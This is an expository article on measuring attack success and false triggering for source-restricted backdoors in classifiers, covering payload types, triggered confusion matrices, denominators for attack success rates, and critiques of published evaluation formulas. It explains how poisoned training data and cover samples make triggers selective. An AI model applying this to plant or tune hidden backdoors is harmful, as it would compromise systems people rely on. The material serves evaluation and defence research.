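# Measuring attack success and false triggering for source-restricted classifier backdoors

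## What a source-restricted backdoor does and what must be measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might identify the person in a photograph, the type of road sign in a picture, or whether an email is spam or legitimate. Most classifiers in the backdoor literature are neural networks, which compute a score for every class and output the class with the highest score. Developers train the network on labelled examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels.

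A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model, most often by tampering with the training examples. The model works normally unless an input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. It then assigns the input to a class that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the trigger a *backdoor pattern*, a term that covers both insertions, such as a square of white pixels, and transformations of the input. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an early example, a road-sign detector that handled ordinary signs well but labelled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it bore a small sticker.

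In a source-restricted backdoor, the attacker wants the trigger to redirect inputs from certain classes, the source classes, and to have no effect on inputs from any other class. A test on source-class inputs alone therefore measures only the first of these two goals.

### Three payloads

The payload is the rule that fixes which true classes go to which labels when the trigger is present. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, wrote it as a function c. If f is the model, x a clean image, y its true class and B(x) the same image with the trigger on it, the attacker wants

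f(x) = y and f(B(x)) = c(y).

In an all-to-one attack, c is a constant, so every triggered input is assigned to the same target class. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on removing backdoors, reproduced a face recogniser with this type of backdoor. It identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the target person.

In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model assign each class the label of a different class. The mapping is usually c(y) = y + 1, so the model labels a triggered 0 as a 1 and a triggered 1 as a 2. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) takes the sum modulo the number of classes, which sends the last class back to the first. Every class is the target of another, rather than all sharing a single target. Gu and colleagues tried this payload on handwritten digits, and their model gave the shifted label to more than 99% of the triggered images.

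The source-restricted payload has two lines. With t as the target class,

c(y) = t if y is a source class,
c(y) = y otherwise.

*One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes a face recogniser with a source-restricted backdoor. The model outputs the name of person D when person A wears the trigger sunglasses, but still outputs B when person B wears them. Person A is the source class, D is the target class, and B is a non-source class, meaning a class that is neither source nor target.

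The second line of the rule is easy to leave out. Popovic and colleagues define their version of the attack, One2One, by the first line alone, which says that inputs from a given victim class go to a given target. A model could satisfy that definition while also sending every other triggered input to the target, which would make it an all-to-one backdoor tested on only one class.

*FreeEagle* (2023), a paper on backdoor detection, treats an all-to-one backdoor as the special case of a source-restricted backdoor in which every class except the target is a source. The two are therefore indistinguishable in a classifier with only two classes. If spam is the source and legitimate mail is the target, there is no other class on which the trigger should have no effect. Telling them apart takes at least three classes, and *T-Miner* (2021) used exactly three, in a classifier of restaurant reviews.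 The trigger phrase turned negative reviews into positive ones, while neutral reviews containing the same phrase were meant to stay neutral.

*FreeEagle* gives two reasons for an attacker to restrict a backdoor to certain source classes. First, someone who discovers the trigger can use it only on inputs from a source class, so the attacker keeps control of the backdoor. Second, the restriction weakens the link between the trigger and the target class, and some detection methods rely on that link being strong. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 review, noted that most attacks and defences up to then had ignored the source class.

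The vocabulary varies a good deal between papers, and a reader who compares them will run into several traps:

- Source-restricted attacks also go by "source-specific", "class-specific" and "partial". All-to-one attacks are often "source-agnostic" or "class-agnostic".
- *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, prints "source-agnostic" in both halves of its definition. The half about a trigger that works only on a specific class should read "source-specific".
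- Miah, Vu and Bi (2026), in *T-Backdoor*, call their source-restricted setting "sample-specific". In *SoK* that phrase means a trigger whose form changes from one input to the next, which is a different matter altogether.
- In *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (2023), "payload" is the output that the attacker wants, and not the rule that maps classes to labels.
- Nguyen and Tran credit *BadNets* with the all-to-one attack. In their digit experiments, though, Gu and colleagues describe an attack on one digit at a time, with triggered images of digit i labelled as digit j, and they ran it for all 90 pairs.

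### Three claims, three measurements

Anyone who reports a working source-restricted backdoor makes two claims about the trigger and one that applies to every backdoor, and each of the three needs its own test.

- The trigger works on the source classes. The evaluator adds it to source-class test inputs and counts how many receive the target label.
- The trigger stays inert elsewhere. The evaluator adds it to inputs from the non-source classes and counts how many of those receive the target label.
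- Clean inputs are unaffected. The evaluator runs the model on inputs without the trigger and compares its accuracy with that of a similar model that has no backdoor.

Early papers covered source-class inputs and clean inputs, but mostly did not address whether the trigger was inert on other classes. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger moved source-class inputs to the target class and inputs without the trigger kept their usual labels. Neither condition covers a warning sign with the attacker's sticker on it. The road-sign results in *BadNets* have the same gap. Gu and colleagues reported that 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs were classified as speed-limit signs, for three different stickers, and they gave clean accuracy for every class. For warning signs with a sticker, the table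 has only "N/A", so readers can't tell whether the sticker affected them. The paper never claimed that it would be harmless there.

*STRIP* (2019), another paper on detection, did state inertness on non-source classes as an aim of the attack, and measured it. The trigger succeeded on an average of 98.20% of source-class images. It also produced the target label on 19.7% of ship images and 12.4% of truck images, both non-source classes. The paper correctly describes these rates as greatly reduced, but a trigger that redirects about one ship image in five is still not inert, and the 98.20% success rate doesn't show this because it covers only source-class images.

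A cover sample is a training input from a non-source class that carries the trigger but keeps its correct label. Cover samples discourage the model from responding to the trigger alone, and attacks such as the targeted contamination attack in *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) depend on them.

Wang and colleagues varied the number of cover samples for their face recogniser and reported source and non-source results separately, which shows how independently the three claims can vary. With 10 cover samples, 97.2% of triggered source images received the target label, against 1.7% of triggered images of other people. With 50 cover samples, the figures fell to 75.8% and 0.6%. Their "non-source" seems to mean everyone but the source person, which would include the target person. Clean accuracy stayed between 95.5% and 95.6% across the four models, so an evaluator who measured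 only clean accuracy would have missed the drop of more than a fifth in the attack's success rate on the source class.

Clean accuracy generally does not show how a classifier responds to the trigger, and the attacker relies on this. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, which attacked one digit at a time, the backdoored network's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network. They concluded that a buyer who validates the model on clean images alone will not find the backdoor.

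### The triggered confusion matrix

An evaluator can summarize how a model responds to the trigger in one table, the triggered confusion matrix. A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the test inputs with that combination. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal. To make the triggered version, the evaluator adds the trigger to every input in the labelled test set, runs the model, and counts each prediction in the row for the input's true class. The same inputs without the trigger give the clean confusion matrix.

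The standard rates are then a matter of choosing rows and columns:

- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs in the source-class rows that fall in the target column. Papers disagree about which inputs belong in this figure, and *SoK*, for instance, divides by all triggered inputs.
- The false-trigger rate (FTR) is the same share for the non-source rows.
- The pooled success rate takes the source and non-source rows together.
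- Clean accuracy comes from the diagonal of the clean matrix, either for all classes at once or one row at a time.

Keeping the true class on the rows of the confusion matrix also avoids confusion over the word "accuracy", because a cell such as "true class stop, predicted class speed limit" has only one meaning. Gu and colleagues score their digit attacks against the attacker's labels, so a low error on triggered images means that the attack worked. In a road-sign experiment where the trigger was meant to cause any wrong label, they score against the true labels, so an accuracy of 1.3% on triggered images also means that the attack worked. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader who misses the switch will mistake a successful attack for a failed one.

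The following example uses invented numbers. A classifier has ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, with 1,000 test images in each. Class 3 is the source and class 7 is the target, which leaves eight non-source classes. One of them, class 5, resembles the source, much as a handwritten 5 can resemble a 3. The evaluator adds the trigger to all 10,000 images and obtains these counts:

| True class | Role | Triggered images | Predicted as 7 | Predicted as any other class |
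|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-source | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| 1 | Non-source | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| 2 | Non-source | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| 3 | Source | 1,000 | 970 | 30 |
| 4 | Non-source | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| 5 | Non-source, resembles class 3 | 1,000 | 260 | 740 |
| 6 | Non-source | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| 7 | Target | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| 8 | Non-source | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| 9 | Non-source | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |

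The full matrix would have ten columns of predictions. The table keeps the column for class 7, the target, and merges the other nine, because the rates that measure how the trigger shifts predictions towards the target need only that column. Only the full matrix would show how many of the 740 class 5 images in the last column were classified correctly and how many were assigned to another wrong class.

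*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) used a similar layout on real models. For classifiers with one source class and one target class, it added the trigger to 1,000 test images from each of the eight remaining classes and recorded, for each class, the share classified as the target. In many of the classifiers, a substantial share of these non-source images were classified as the target.

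In the row for class 7, 990 images received the target label, but that label is also the correct one, so a model with no backdoor would probably have produced nearly the same count. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) contains a real example of this problem. Its triggers make a filter pass spam as legitimate mail, and it reports separate scores for triggered spam and triggered legitimate mail. Both scores are high, but only the spam score is evidence of a backdoor, because legitimate mail already belonged in that class.

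The rows with 20 images in the target column have a milder version of the same problem. Ordinary classifiers make mistakes, so the model might have assigned label 7 to some of those images even without the trigger. To determine how many, the evaluator needs the matching row of the clean matrix, from the same model and the same 1,000 images.

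## Choosing which inputs count towards attack success

The triggered confusion matrix contains every count needed to compute the attack success rate, but evaluators must still choose which rows to include. Published work makes this choice in at least three ways. The choice barely changes the result for a strong all-to-one backdoor, but it can change the measured success rate of a source-restricted one from 97% to 15%.

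### Three denominators for one model

In the ten-class example, with class 3 as the source and class 7 as the target, the model gave label 7 to 970 of the 1,000 source images, 400 of the 8,000 non-source images and 990 of the 1,000 target-class images.

| Inputs counted | Images given label 7 | Images counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source class only | 970 | 1,000 | 97.0% |
| All classes except the target | 970 + 400 = 1,370 | 9,000 | 15.2% |
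| All classes | 1,370 + 990 = 2,360 | 10,000 | 23.6% |

The 97.0% is the ASR and the 15.2% is the pooled success rate. The 23.6% has no settled name, but "all-input rate" describes it well enough. All three come from the same model and the same predictions. Someone who saw only the 15.2% would probably conclude that the attack had failed, although the trigger works on 97% of the images the attacker wants to redirect.

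The gap follows from counting. Suppose a classifier has K classes with n test inputs in each, and m of those classes are sources. Apart from the target, that leaves K − 1 − m non-source classes. Let a be the share of triggered source inputs that receive the target label, f the same share for non-source inputs (the false-trigger rate), and r the share of triggered target-class inputs that keep the target label. The target column of the matrix then contains mna source inputs, (K − 1 − m)nf non-source inputs and nr target-class inputs. Dividing by the number of inputs counted cancels n:

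- ASR = a
- Pooled success rate = (ma + (K − 1 − m)f) / (K − 1)
- All-input rate = (ma + (K − 1 − m)f + r) / K

The example has K = 10, m = 1, a = 0.97, f = 0.05 and r = 0.99. The pooled rate is (0.97 + 0.40)/9 = 0.152, and the all-input rate is (0.97 + 0.40 + 0.99)/10 = 0.236. If the classes differ in size, the evaluator weights each class's rate by its number of test inputs.

The pooled rate is easier to interpret in another form:

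Pooled success rate = f + (m / (K − 1)) × (a − f)

The pooled rate is an average of the ASR (a) and the false-trigger rate (f), weighted by the shares of source and non-source inputs. With one source among nine classes, the ASR gets a weight of only one ninth, so the pooled rate mostly measures false triggering and rises as the backdoor becomes less selective. A perfect one-source attack, with a = 1 and f = 0, scores 11.1%. If the same trigger also redirected half of all non-source inputs, it would score 55.6%, so ranking source-restricted attacks by this rate would place the less selective attack higher.

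In an all-to-one attack, every class except the target is a source, so m = K − 1, the f term disappears and the pooled rate equals a. Many papers define success over all inputs outside the target class, which is correct for the all-to-one attacks they study. Once the attacker restricts the payload to certain source classes, this definition no longer measures success on those classes alone.

### Why target-class inputs stay out of the count

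Counting class 7 images as successes credits the attacker with the classifier's correct classifications, since 7 is the true label for those images. For example, if an all-to-one attack fails completely because the trigger does nothing, and the classifier makes no mistakes, then a = 0 and r = 1, and the all-input rate is 1/K. The failed attack still scores 50% with two classes, 10% with ten and 0.1% with a thousand.

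*Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports results that happen to match the ten-class case almost exactly. Its "trigger" is an operation on the model rather than the usual change to the input. The backdoor activates when someone quantizes the model, which means converting its internal numbers to a less precise format. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a backdoor built for one quantization method would respond to a different one, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equal classes. In three of the combinations it did not, and the ASR was between 0.07% and 0.10%. In those same three tests, between 10.09% and 10.23% of all test images received the target label. The paper prints both figures side by side, but a reader who had only the larger one might take it as evidence of a weak attack.

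Popovic and colleagues deliberately count target-class inputs because this keeps the denominator the same across classes, which is convenient for a detector that searches for a trigger separately for each possible target label. They add that including these inputs makes little difference, especially when the ASR is close to 100%.

For all-to-one attacks, the algebra supports them. The all-input rate exceeds the pooled rate by (r − pooled rate)/K, which is half a percentage point with ten classes, a pooled rate of 95% and r = 1. The gap grows as the attack weakens, and it grows faster with fewer classes. With r still at 1, a pooled rate of 20% becomes an all-input rate of 28% with ten classes and 60% with two. A source-restricted backdoor normally has a low pooled rate even when the attack works perfectly, so a high ASR does not make the difference small. In the running example, the difference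 is 8.4 points.

Counting target-class inputs also shrinks the measured differences between attacks, multiplying them by (K − 1)/K. In a two-class problem, an improvement of 20 points appears as 10. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) compares the success rates of text attack variants on three datasets, each with two classes, such as hateful and clean posts or positive and negative reviews. It computes the ASR only over test samples whose original label is not the target, which is the safe choice with two classes.

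The opposite mistake is to leave target-class inputs out of the successes but keep them in the total. With K equal classes, a perfect all-to-one attack then scores only (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues print an ASR formula of this kind, which counts successes among images outside the target class but divides by the size of the whole test set.

Their results cannot have come from that formula as printed. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes of roughly equal size, every ASR they report is above 98%, but the formula caps ASR at about 90%. Their deepfake-detection results are stronger evidence because the comparison doesn't depend on class sizes. One attack uses "real" as the target class and another uses "fake". Under the printed formula, the first ASR cannot exceed the share of fakes in the test set and the second cannot exceed the share of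 real images, so the two can total at most 100%. For one model, they report 98.47% and 83.51%, which total 181.98%.

Dividing by the number of non-target images would not reproduce their figures either. On TinyImageNet, one model assigned every test image to the target class after quantization, so the corrected formula would give an ASR of nearly 100%. The reported ASR is 77.64%, almost identical to the model's 77.71% accuracy before quantization. The count probably included only images that the model had classified correctly beforehand, a restriction that does not appear in the formula.

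The size of each distortion depends on the number of classes. The table assumes equal class sizes and a classifier that makes no ordinary mistakes. The 43-class row matches the German road-sign benchmark that Nguyen and Tran used, although its classes vary in size.

| Number of classes | Failed all-to-one attack, all-input rate | Perfect all-to-one attack, non-target successes divided by all inputs | Perfect one-source attack, pooled success rate |
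|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 11.1% |
| 43 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With two classes, a total failure and a perfect attack can both come out at 50%, depending on which mistake the evaluator makes.

### The definitions that papers print

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, give the cleanest version of the usual definition. Writing T(x) for the input with the trigger added and t for the target class, their ASR is

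Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ].

This is the probability that the model outputs the target label for a triggered input whose true class is not the target. For an all-to-one attack, this is the ASR over every source class. Applying the definition unchanged to the running example gives the pooled rate of 15.2%.

Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, use the same denominator and state that they consider only the all-to-one setting. Excluding the target class matters more than usual here because they study backdoors whose success rate the attacker has deliberately kept low, defined as an ASR above zero and below a preset limit. If they counted target-class inputs, a ten-class model with a true rate of 5% would score about 14.5%, and a model that did not respond to the trigger at all would score about 10%, making a low limit hard to interpret. Papers that share an author can still use different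 denominators, as Ting Yu also co-wrote *DeBackdoor* with Popovic and colleagues, which includes target-class inputs.

Sometimes the convention changes within a single paper. *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) reports success rates on handwritten digits for several target digits. The table caption describes the rate as an average over all the test digits, but the text describes the same numbers as an average over all the test digits "(except t)", where t is the target digit. The text is more likely to be right, since the paper's formal definition of a successful attack also requires the true class to differ from the target.

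How much this matters depends on which cell of the table the reader wants to use. The highest rate is 99%. If that did include the target digit, and every image of the target digit kept its label, the rate on the other nine digits would be 98.9%. The lowest is 23%, with digit 4 as the target, and the same correction would bring it down to 14.4%. The correction comes from turning the earlier formula around:

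Pooled success rate = (K × all-input rate − r) / (K − 1)

For an all-to-one attack this recovers the ASR. For a source-restricted attack it recovers only the pooled rate, which still mixes a with f.

In *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020) describe a calculation of attack success that excludes no inputs. They query the model with the test dataset and take the target label as the expected output. The attack adds no pattern to the input. The backdoor activates when the model randomly switches off a particular neuron, so they send each input many times and count a success if the target label comes up at least once. Correctly classified target-class images would count as successes on the first query.

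The reported success rates on CIFAR-10 are roughly 46%, 80% and 92% for 500, 1,500 and 2,500 queries per input. If these rates include target-class images, and all of those images count as successes, the rates on the other nine classes are about 40%, 78% and 91%. Excluding the target class would then make the attack look noticeably weaker at 500 queries but much the same at 2,500.

None of these definitions singles out source classes, and most of the authors had no reason to do so, because they were studying attacks on every class. The problem comes when someone borrows a formula for a source-restricted backdoor. Applied literally to the running example, with class 7 as the expected output for every input, the definitions give these results:

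| Definition | Successes | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues; Kirci and Gursoy; Riaz and Yu | 1,370 | 9,000 | 15.2% |
| Barni and colleagues, text | 1,370 | 9,000 | 15.2% |
| Barni and colleagues, caption | 2,360 | 10,000 | 23.6% |
| Salem and colleagues | 2,360 | 10,000 | 23.6% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, printed formula | 1,370 at most | 10,000 | 13.7% at most |

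The last row is an upper limit because that formula also excludes any image that the model assigned to the target class before the trigger was added.

### When the attacker's label depends on the true class

*DeBackdoor* is missing from the table because its formula does not use a fixed target label. Popovic and colleagues compare each prediction with φ(y), the label the attacker wants for inputs of class y. This is the same as the payload function c(y), and it lets the formula also cover all-to-all attacks.

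In an all-to-all attack with c(y) = y + 1, the successes lie in one cell of each row of the triggered confusion matrix, next to the diagonal, rather than in a single column. A correctly classified input never receives the attacker's label, so the evaluator excludes no inputs and divides by the total number of test inputs. If the attack fails completely, only ordinary misclassifications into the next class count as successes, so the score is close to zero.

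One rule covers all three payloads: count an input only if the attacker's label for it differs from its true label.

- In an all-to-one attack, the two labels coincide only for the target class, so the rule removes that class and keeps the rest.
- In an all-to-all attack they never coincide, and every input stays in.
- In a source-restricted attack they coincide for the target class and for every non-source class, which leaves the source classes alone in the denominator.

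So the source-only ASR is the usual exclusion of target-class inputs, applied consistently to a payload that leaves most labels alone.

An evaluator who skips this rule and scores a source-restricted backdoor against c(y) on the whole test set gets a misleadingly high score. Since c(y) = y for non-source classes, every non-source image that the model classifies correctly counts as a success. In the running example, the total could reach 970 + 990 + 7,600 = 9,560 of 10,000 images, or 95.6%. This would not confirm the 97.0% ASR, because a model with no backdoor and 99% accuracy on every class would score about 89% by the same method. The score measures how closely the model follows the whole payload, which is mostly ordinary classification.

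The One2One definition of Popovic and colleagues avoids this because it covers only the victim class. However, their general formula divides by the whole dataset, and it is unclear how it applies to inputs from other classes. The natural reading is to limit the dataset to the victim class. They do something similar when they search for all-to-all backdoors. They run each search on validation images from a single source class and score each candidate trigger against one target label for that class, so the denominator includes only images from the source class.

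When a model has several triggers, the rule needs to be applied to each trigger separately. Barni and colleagues trained a digit classifier with one trigger for target 5 and another for target 9. Their formal definition of success covers only inputs from outside both target classes, which is stricter than necessary. The correct label for a handwritten 9 isn't 5, so a 9 with the trigger for 5 can count as a test of that trigger.

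### What evaluation code counts

Reported attack success rates depend on the evaluation script as well as the published definition. The script that accompanies *WaNet* adds the trigger to every test image, compares each prediction with the attacker's label, and divides the number of matches by the total number of images. It does not filter images by true class, so in all-to-one mode, where the attacker's label is the same for every image, it returns the all-input rate. In all-to-all mode, the attacker's label is the label of the class after the image's true class.

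With ten classes of equal size, a trigger with no effect therefore scores about 10% in all-to-one mode and close to zero in all-to-all mode. The script has no source-restricted mode. To create one, an evaluator would have to add both the payload and the selection of source-class images.

The missing filter barely changes the measured success rate of the strong all-to-one attacks in the *WaNet* paper. Nguyen and Tran report a rate of 99.55% on CIFAR-10. If that figure came from this script and the model still assigned every target-class image to the target class, the rate on the other nine classes was 99.50%.

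BackdoorBench is a public benchmark with implementations of 16 attacks and 28 defences. Its downloadable packages include the backdoored model and a triggered test set, and its analysis tools include a script for confusion matrices. The README does not state which inputs count towards the ASR.

BackdoorBench's guide *Build Your Own Backdoor Dataset* explains how the toolkit stores triggered data. An indicator with one entry per sample marks which inputs receive the trigger. For each marked input, the software applies the trigger to the image, computes the attacker's label from the original one, and saves the image with both labels. A program that requests a sample can get the attacker's label, the original label, the sample's position in the original dataset and a flag showing whether it has the trigger. An optional setting swaps the two labels so that an existing test routine can score predictions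 against the true class without code changes.

That is enough for any of the three denominators. An evaluator can mark only source-class inputs and get the ASR directly, or mark all inputs and sort the predictions by original label afterwards. Marking all inputs is better because it yields the whole triggered confusion matrix in one run. Neither the guide nor the README describes a filter for target-class test inputs, so the BackdoorBench documentation shows that source-only counting is possible but doesn't show that it is the default.

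The guide's label function maps the true label to the attacker's label, so it could encode a source-restricted payload exactly by leaving non-source labels unchanged. If a test routine then compared predictions with the attacker's label over all marked inputs, it would produce the inflated payload score from the previous section, 95.6% in the running example. Selecting only source-class inputs before the comparison avoids this.

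Two quick checks show which inputs a script counts when this is undocumented. The first is to print the denominator. In the running example, it is 1,000 if the script counts only source-class inputs, 9,000 if it excludes only the target class, and 10,000 if it counts every input. The second is to run the script with an all-to-one payload on an accurate model that has no backdoor. With ten equal classes, a result near 10% suggests that the script counts target-class inputs, while a result near zero suggests that it excludes them. The second check works poorly with a thousand classes, where the two results differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

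### Averaging over several source classes

With one source class, the ASR is a single fraction. With several, the evaluator can either divide the total number of successes by the total number of source-class inputs, or compute a rate for each source class and take the mean. The two results are identical if the classes are equal in size.

When source classes differ in size, averaging over inputs and averaging over classes can give very different attack success rates (ASRs). Suppose a backdoor in a road-sign classifier has two source classes, and the trigger redirects 882 of the 900 stop signs and 50 of the 100 yield signs in the test set. The ASR is 93.2% (932/1,000) when averaged over inputs, but 74% (the mean of 98% and 50%) when averaged over classes.

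Both figures are correct. The average by input is the chance that the trigger works on a source image drawn at random from this test set, and it carries over to real use only if the same mix of signs turns up there. The average by class weights each source class equally, which fits an attacker who wants the trigger to work on all of them. The 100 yield signs then count as much as the 900 stop signs, so chance variation in a small class has more influence on the result. The most useful fact in this example is that the trigger works only half the time on yield signs, and neither average shows it. Reporting the per-class rates and counts takes two lines and lets readers compute either average.

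If the source classes have different targets, the evaluator scores each class against its own target label and then averages the rates in the same way. For example, if the attack sends stop signs to "speed limit" and yield signs to "no entry", the two rates come from different columns of the matrix but can still be averaged.

Whichever average the evaluator uses, the list of source classes has to come from the payload, not from the results. In their road-sign experiments, Barni and colleagues used 16 classes of sign, which leaves 15 besides the target, and averaged the success rate over the 7 classes on which the attack worked best, as they state openly. Such an average overstates the success rate over all 15 classes unless the attack works equally well on all of them. If the seven best classes average 90%, the average by class over all 15 could be anywhere from 42%, if the trigger never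 worked on the other eight, to 90%.

Those seven classes are not source classes either, since the attacker wanted the trigger to work on every sign. With a source-restricted backdoor, choosing source classes after seeing the results distorts both the ASR and the false-trigger rate. In the running example, the trigger causes 26% of class 5 images to be classified as the target, even though class 5 is a non-source class. If an evaluator counted class 5 as a source class, the ASR would fall from 97.0% to 61.5% and the false-trigger rate from 5% to 2%. The backdoor would look less effective and more selective even though the model's predictions were the same.

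## Measuring false triggering on non-source classes

The false-trigger rate (FTR) is the share of triggered non-source inputs that receive the target label. In the ten-class example it is 400 out of 8,000, or 5.0%.

### The average rate and the worst class

Seven of the eight non-source classes have a false-trigger rate of 2%, and class 5, which resembles the source, has a rate of 26%. The mean across the eight classes is 5.0%, which hides the high rate for class 5.

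The average is the chance that the trigger redirects a random non-source test input to the target class. It estimates how often people would set off the backdoor by accident, such as how often a face recogniser would mistake ordinary visitors wearing the trigger sunglasses for the target person. The estimate holds only if the test set has roughly the same mix of classes as real use.

The worst class's false-trigger rate matters more when someone claims that the trigger works only on the source class. In the example, that claim fails for about one in four class 5 images. It also matters more when mistakes on one class do more harm than mistakes on others, as they would if class 5 were stop signs.

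The average rate gives only a loose upper bound on the rate for the worst class. With N non-source classes of equal size and an average rate f, the worst class can reach N × f, capped at 100%. In the example, the bound is 8 × 5% = 40%. With 41 non-source classes, an average of 2.4% could mean that the trigger always works on one class and never on the other 40. Per-class rates are therefore most useful for classifiers with many classes, but they also take up the most space there. Listing the five or ten worst classes, with the number of images behind each rate, is a reasonable compromise.

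The false-triggering rate should exclude the target class as well as the source, but "non-source" is easily misread as "every class except the source". Including the target class raises the rate to (400 + 990)/9,000 = 15.4%, about three times the true figure. Even a backdoor with no false triggering would score about 11%. In general, with K equally sized classes, m sources and a share r of triggered target-class inputs that keep their label, this floor is r/(K − m).

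Given that floor, Wang and colleagues probably left the target person out of the non-source classes in their face-recognition tests, or at least did not count that person's images as successes. Their lowest non-source rate is 0.6%, and their face dataset has 60 people. If the test images are spread about evenly over those people, the target person's own images would add about 1.6 percentage points to the rate, even with a trigger that did nothing.

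### How far a trigger spreads without cover samples

The FTR of a backdoor built with cover samples is hard to interpret without a baseline. Tang and colleagues provide one for GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. They first poisoned the training data without cover samples, using 200 triggered images from a single source class, or 0.5% of the training set. The trigger then moved 99.6% of source-class images and 54.6% of images across all classes to the target label. They also put the trigger on random images that belonged to no class, which they call trigger-only images, and the model gave 98.7% of those the target label.

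The 54.6% is an all-input rate, because it includes the source class and the target class as well as the rest. Rearranging the formula for that rate gives

FTR = (K × all-input rate − m × ASR − r) / (K − 1 − m)

With K = 43, m = 1 and r close to 1, the FTR is about 52%. This is an estimate because it assumes the classes are equal in size, and GTSRB's classes are not. The table shows the same correction for several of their runs, each averaged over five repetitions.

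| Source classes | Attack images | Source success | Target label, all classes | Target label, trigger-only | Estimated FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 99.6% | 54.6% | 98.7% | 52% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 63.2% | 100% | 61% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 99.1% | 83.1% | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 99.6% | 67.1% | 100% | 66% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 99.4% | 95.8% | 100% | 95% |

Adding source classes increases false triggering on non-source classes more than adding images from the same class does. Showing this requires correcting the all-class rate, which would rise with the number of source classes even if false triggering did not. Source success barely changes across the five rows, so measuring it alone would make the attacks look nearly identical.

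These runs show that a model trained with the trigger on only one class can also respond to it on about half of the signs in other classes. None of the runs is a failed source-restricted backdoor, because the training data included nothing to teach the model to ignore the trigger on other signs.

Tang and colleagues take the trigger-only result as evidence that the model recognises the trigger separately from the object in the picture. That seems right, but it doesn't explain the gap between 98.7% and 52%. The gap probably arises because a real sign contains evidence for its own class that competes with the trigger, while a random image contains little competing evidence. A trigger-only test is therefore a poor substitute for a test on real non-source inputs.

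An average across 41 classes also doesn't show whether the trigger works on half the images in every class or on every image in half the classes. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis measured a separate rate for each class, which they called the "class collateral damage rate". They used CIFAR-10, with automobile as the source and truck as the target, and trained 25 classifiers for each of two triggers. One trigger changed four pixels, and the other added a faint pattern to the whole image. With eight non-source classes, that gives 200 rates per trigger.

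The false triggering is visible only in the class-by-class rates, not in the usual measures. Mean ASR was 97.8% for the four-pixel trigger and 97.4% for the faint pattern, and mean clean accuracy was within 0.3 points of that of models without a backdoor. The paper presents the class-by-class rates as histograms that pool the eight classes, so readers cannot tell which classes were affected or compute an exact average.

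In their detection experiments, the detector output the most likely pair of source and target classes, and it sometimes got the source wrong. In every such case, the true trigger redirected more than 88.4% of the images from the wrongly identified source class. These classes were effectively sources, although the attacker had not chosen them. If one such class were at 88.4% and the other seven non-source classes were at zero, the average FTR would be only about 11%.

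Xiang and colleagues explain the damage by resemblance to the source class. A model that has learned to respond to the trigger on an automobile may respond to it on anything with enough of an automobile's features. Resemblance to the target class could have the same effect, since a weaker response to the trigger is enough to misclassify an image that already looks a little like a truck. Automobiles and trucks resemble each other, so this pair makes the two explanations hard to distinguish. A pair of dissimilar classes would be better, together with a clean confusion matrix showing whether the affected class is normally mistaken for the source or for the target.

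### Target label or any error

An evaluator could count every triggered non-source input that the model misclassifies, rather than only those it gives the target label. This any-error rate is always at least as high as the target-label rate, because it also includes ordinary mistakes and errors the trigger causes in other ways, such as by covering part of a sign.

There is a case for measuring both kinds of error. The payload requires non-source inputs to keep their correct labels, so a trigger that makes the classifier label a yield sign "no entry" violates it even if the target is "speed limit". But such an error is not an activation of the backdoor, and a single figure that mixes the two is hard to use.

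Wang and colleagues report both the non-source success rate and the accuracy on "cover samples", which are images of people other than the source wearing the trigger sunglasses. Subtracting that accuracy from 100% gives an any-error rate, which can be compared with the non-source success rate if both were measured on the same kind of test image.

| Cover samples | Source success | Non-source success | Any error on cover samples | Error on clean images |
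|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.2% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 84.2% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 80.1% | 0.8% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 75.8% | 0.6% | 4.5% | 4.4% |

With 50 cover samples, the any-error rate is 4.5%, more than seven times the non-source success rate. The model would make almost all of these errors without the trigger, so treating the 4.5% as false triggering would make the backdoor seem much less selective than it is. Between the first row and the last, the any-error rate falls by less than a quarter, while the non-source success rate falls by almost two thirds.

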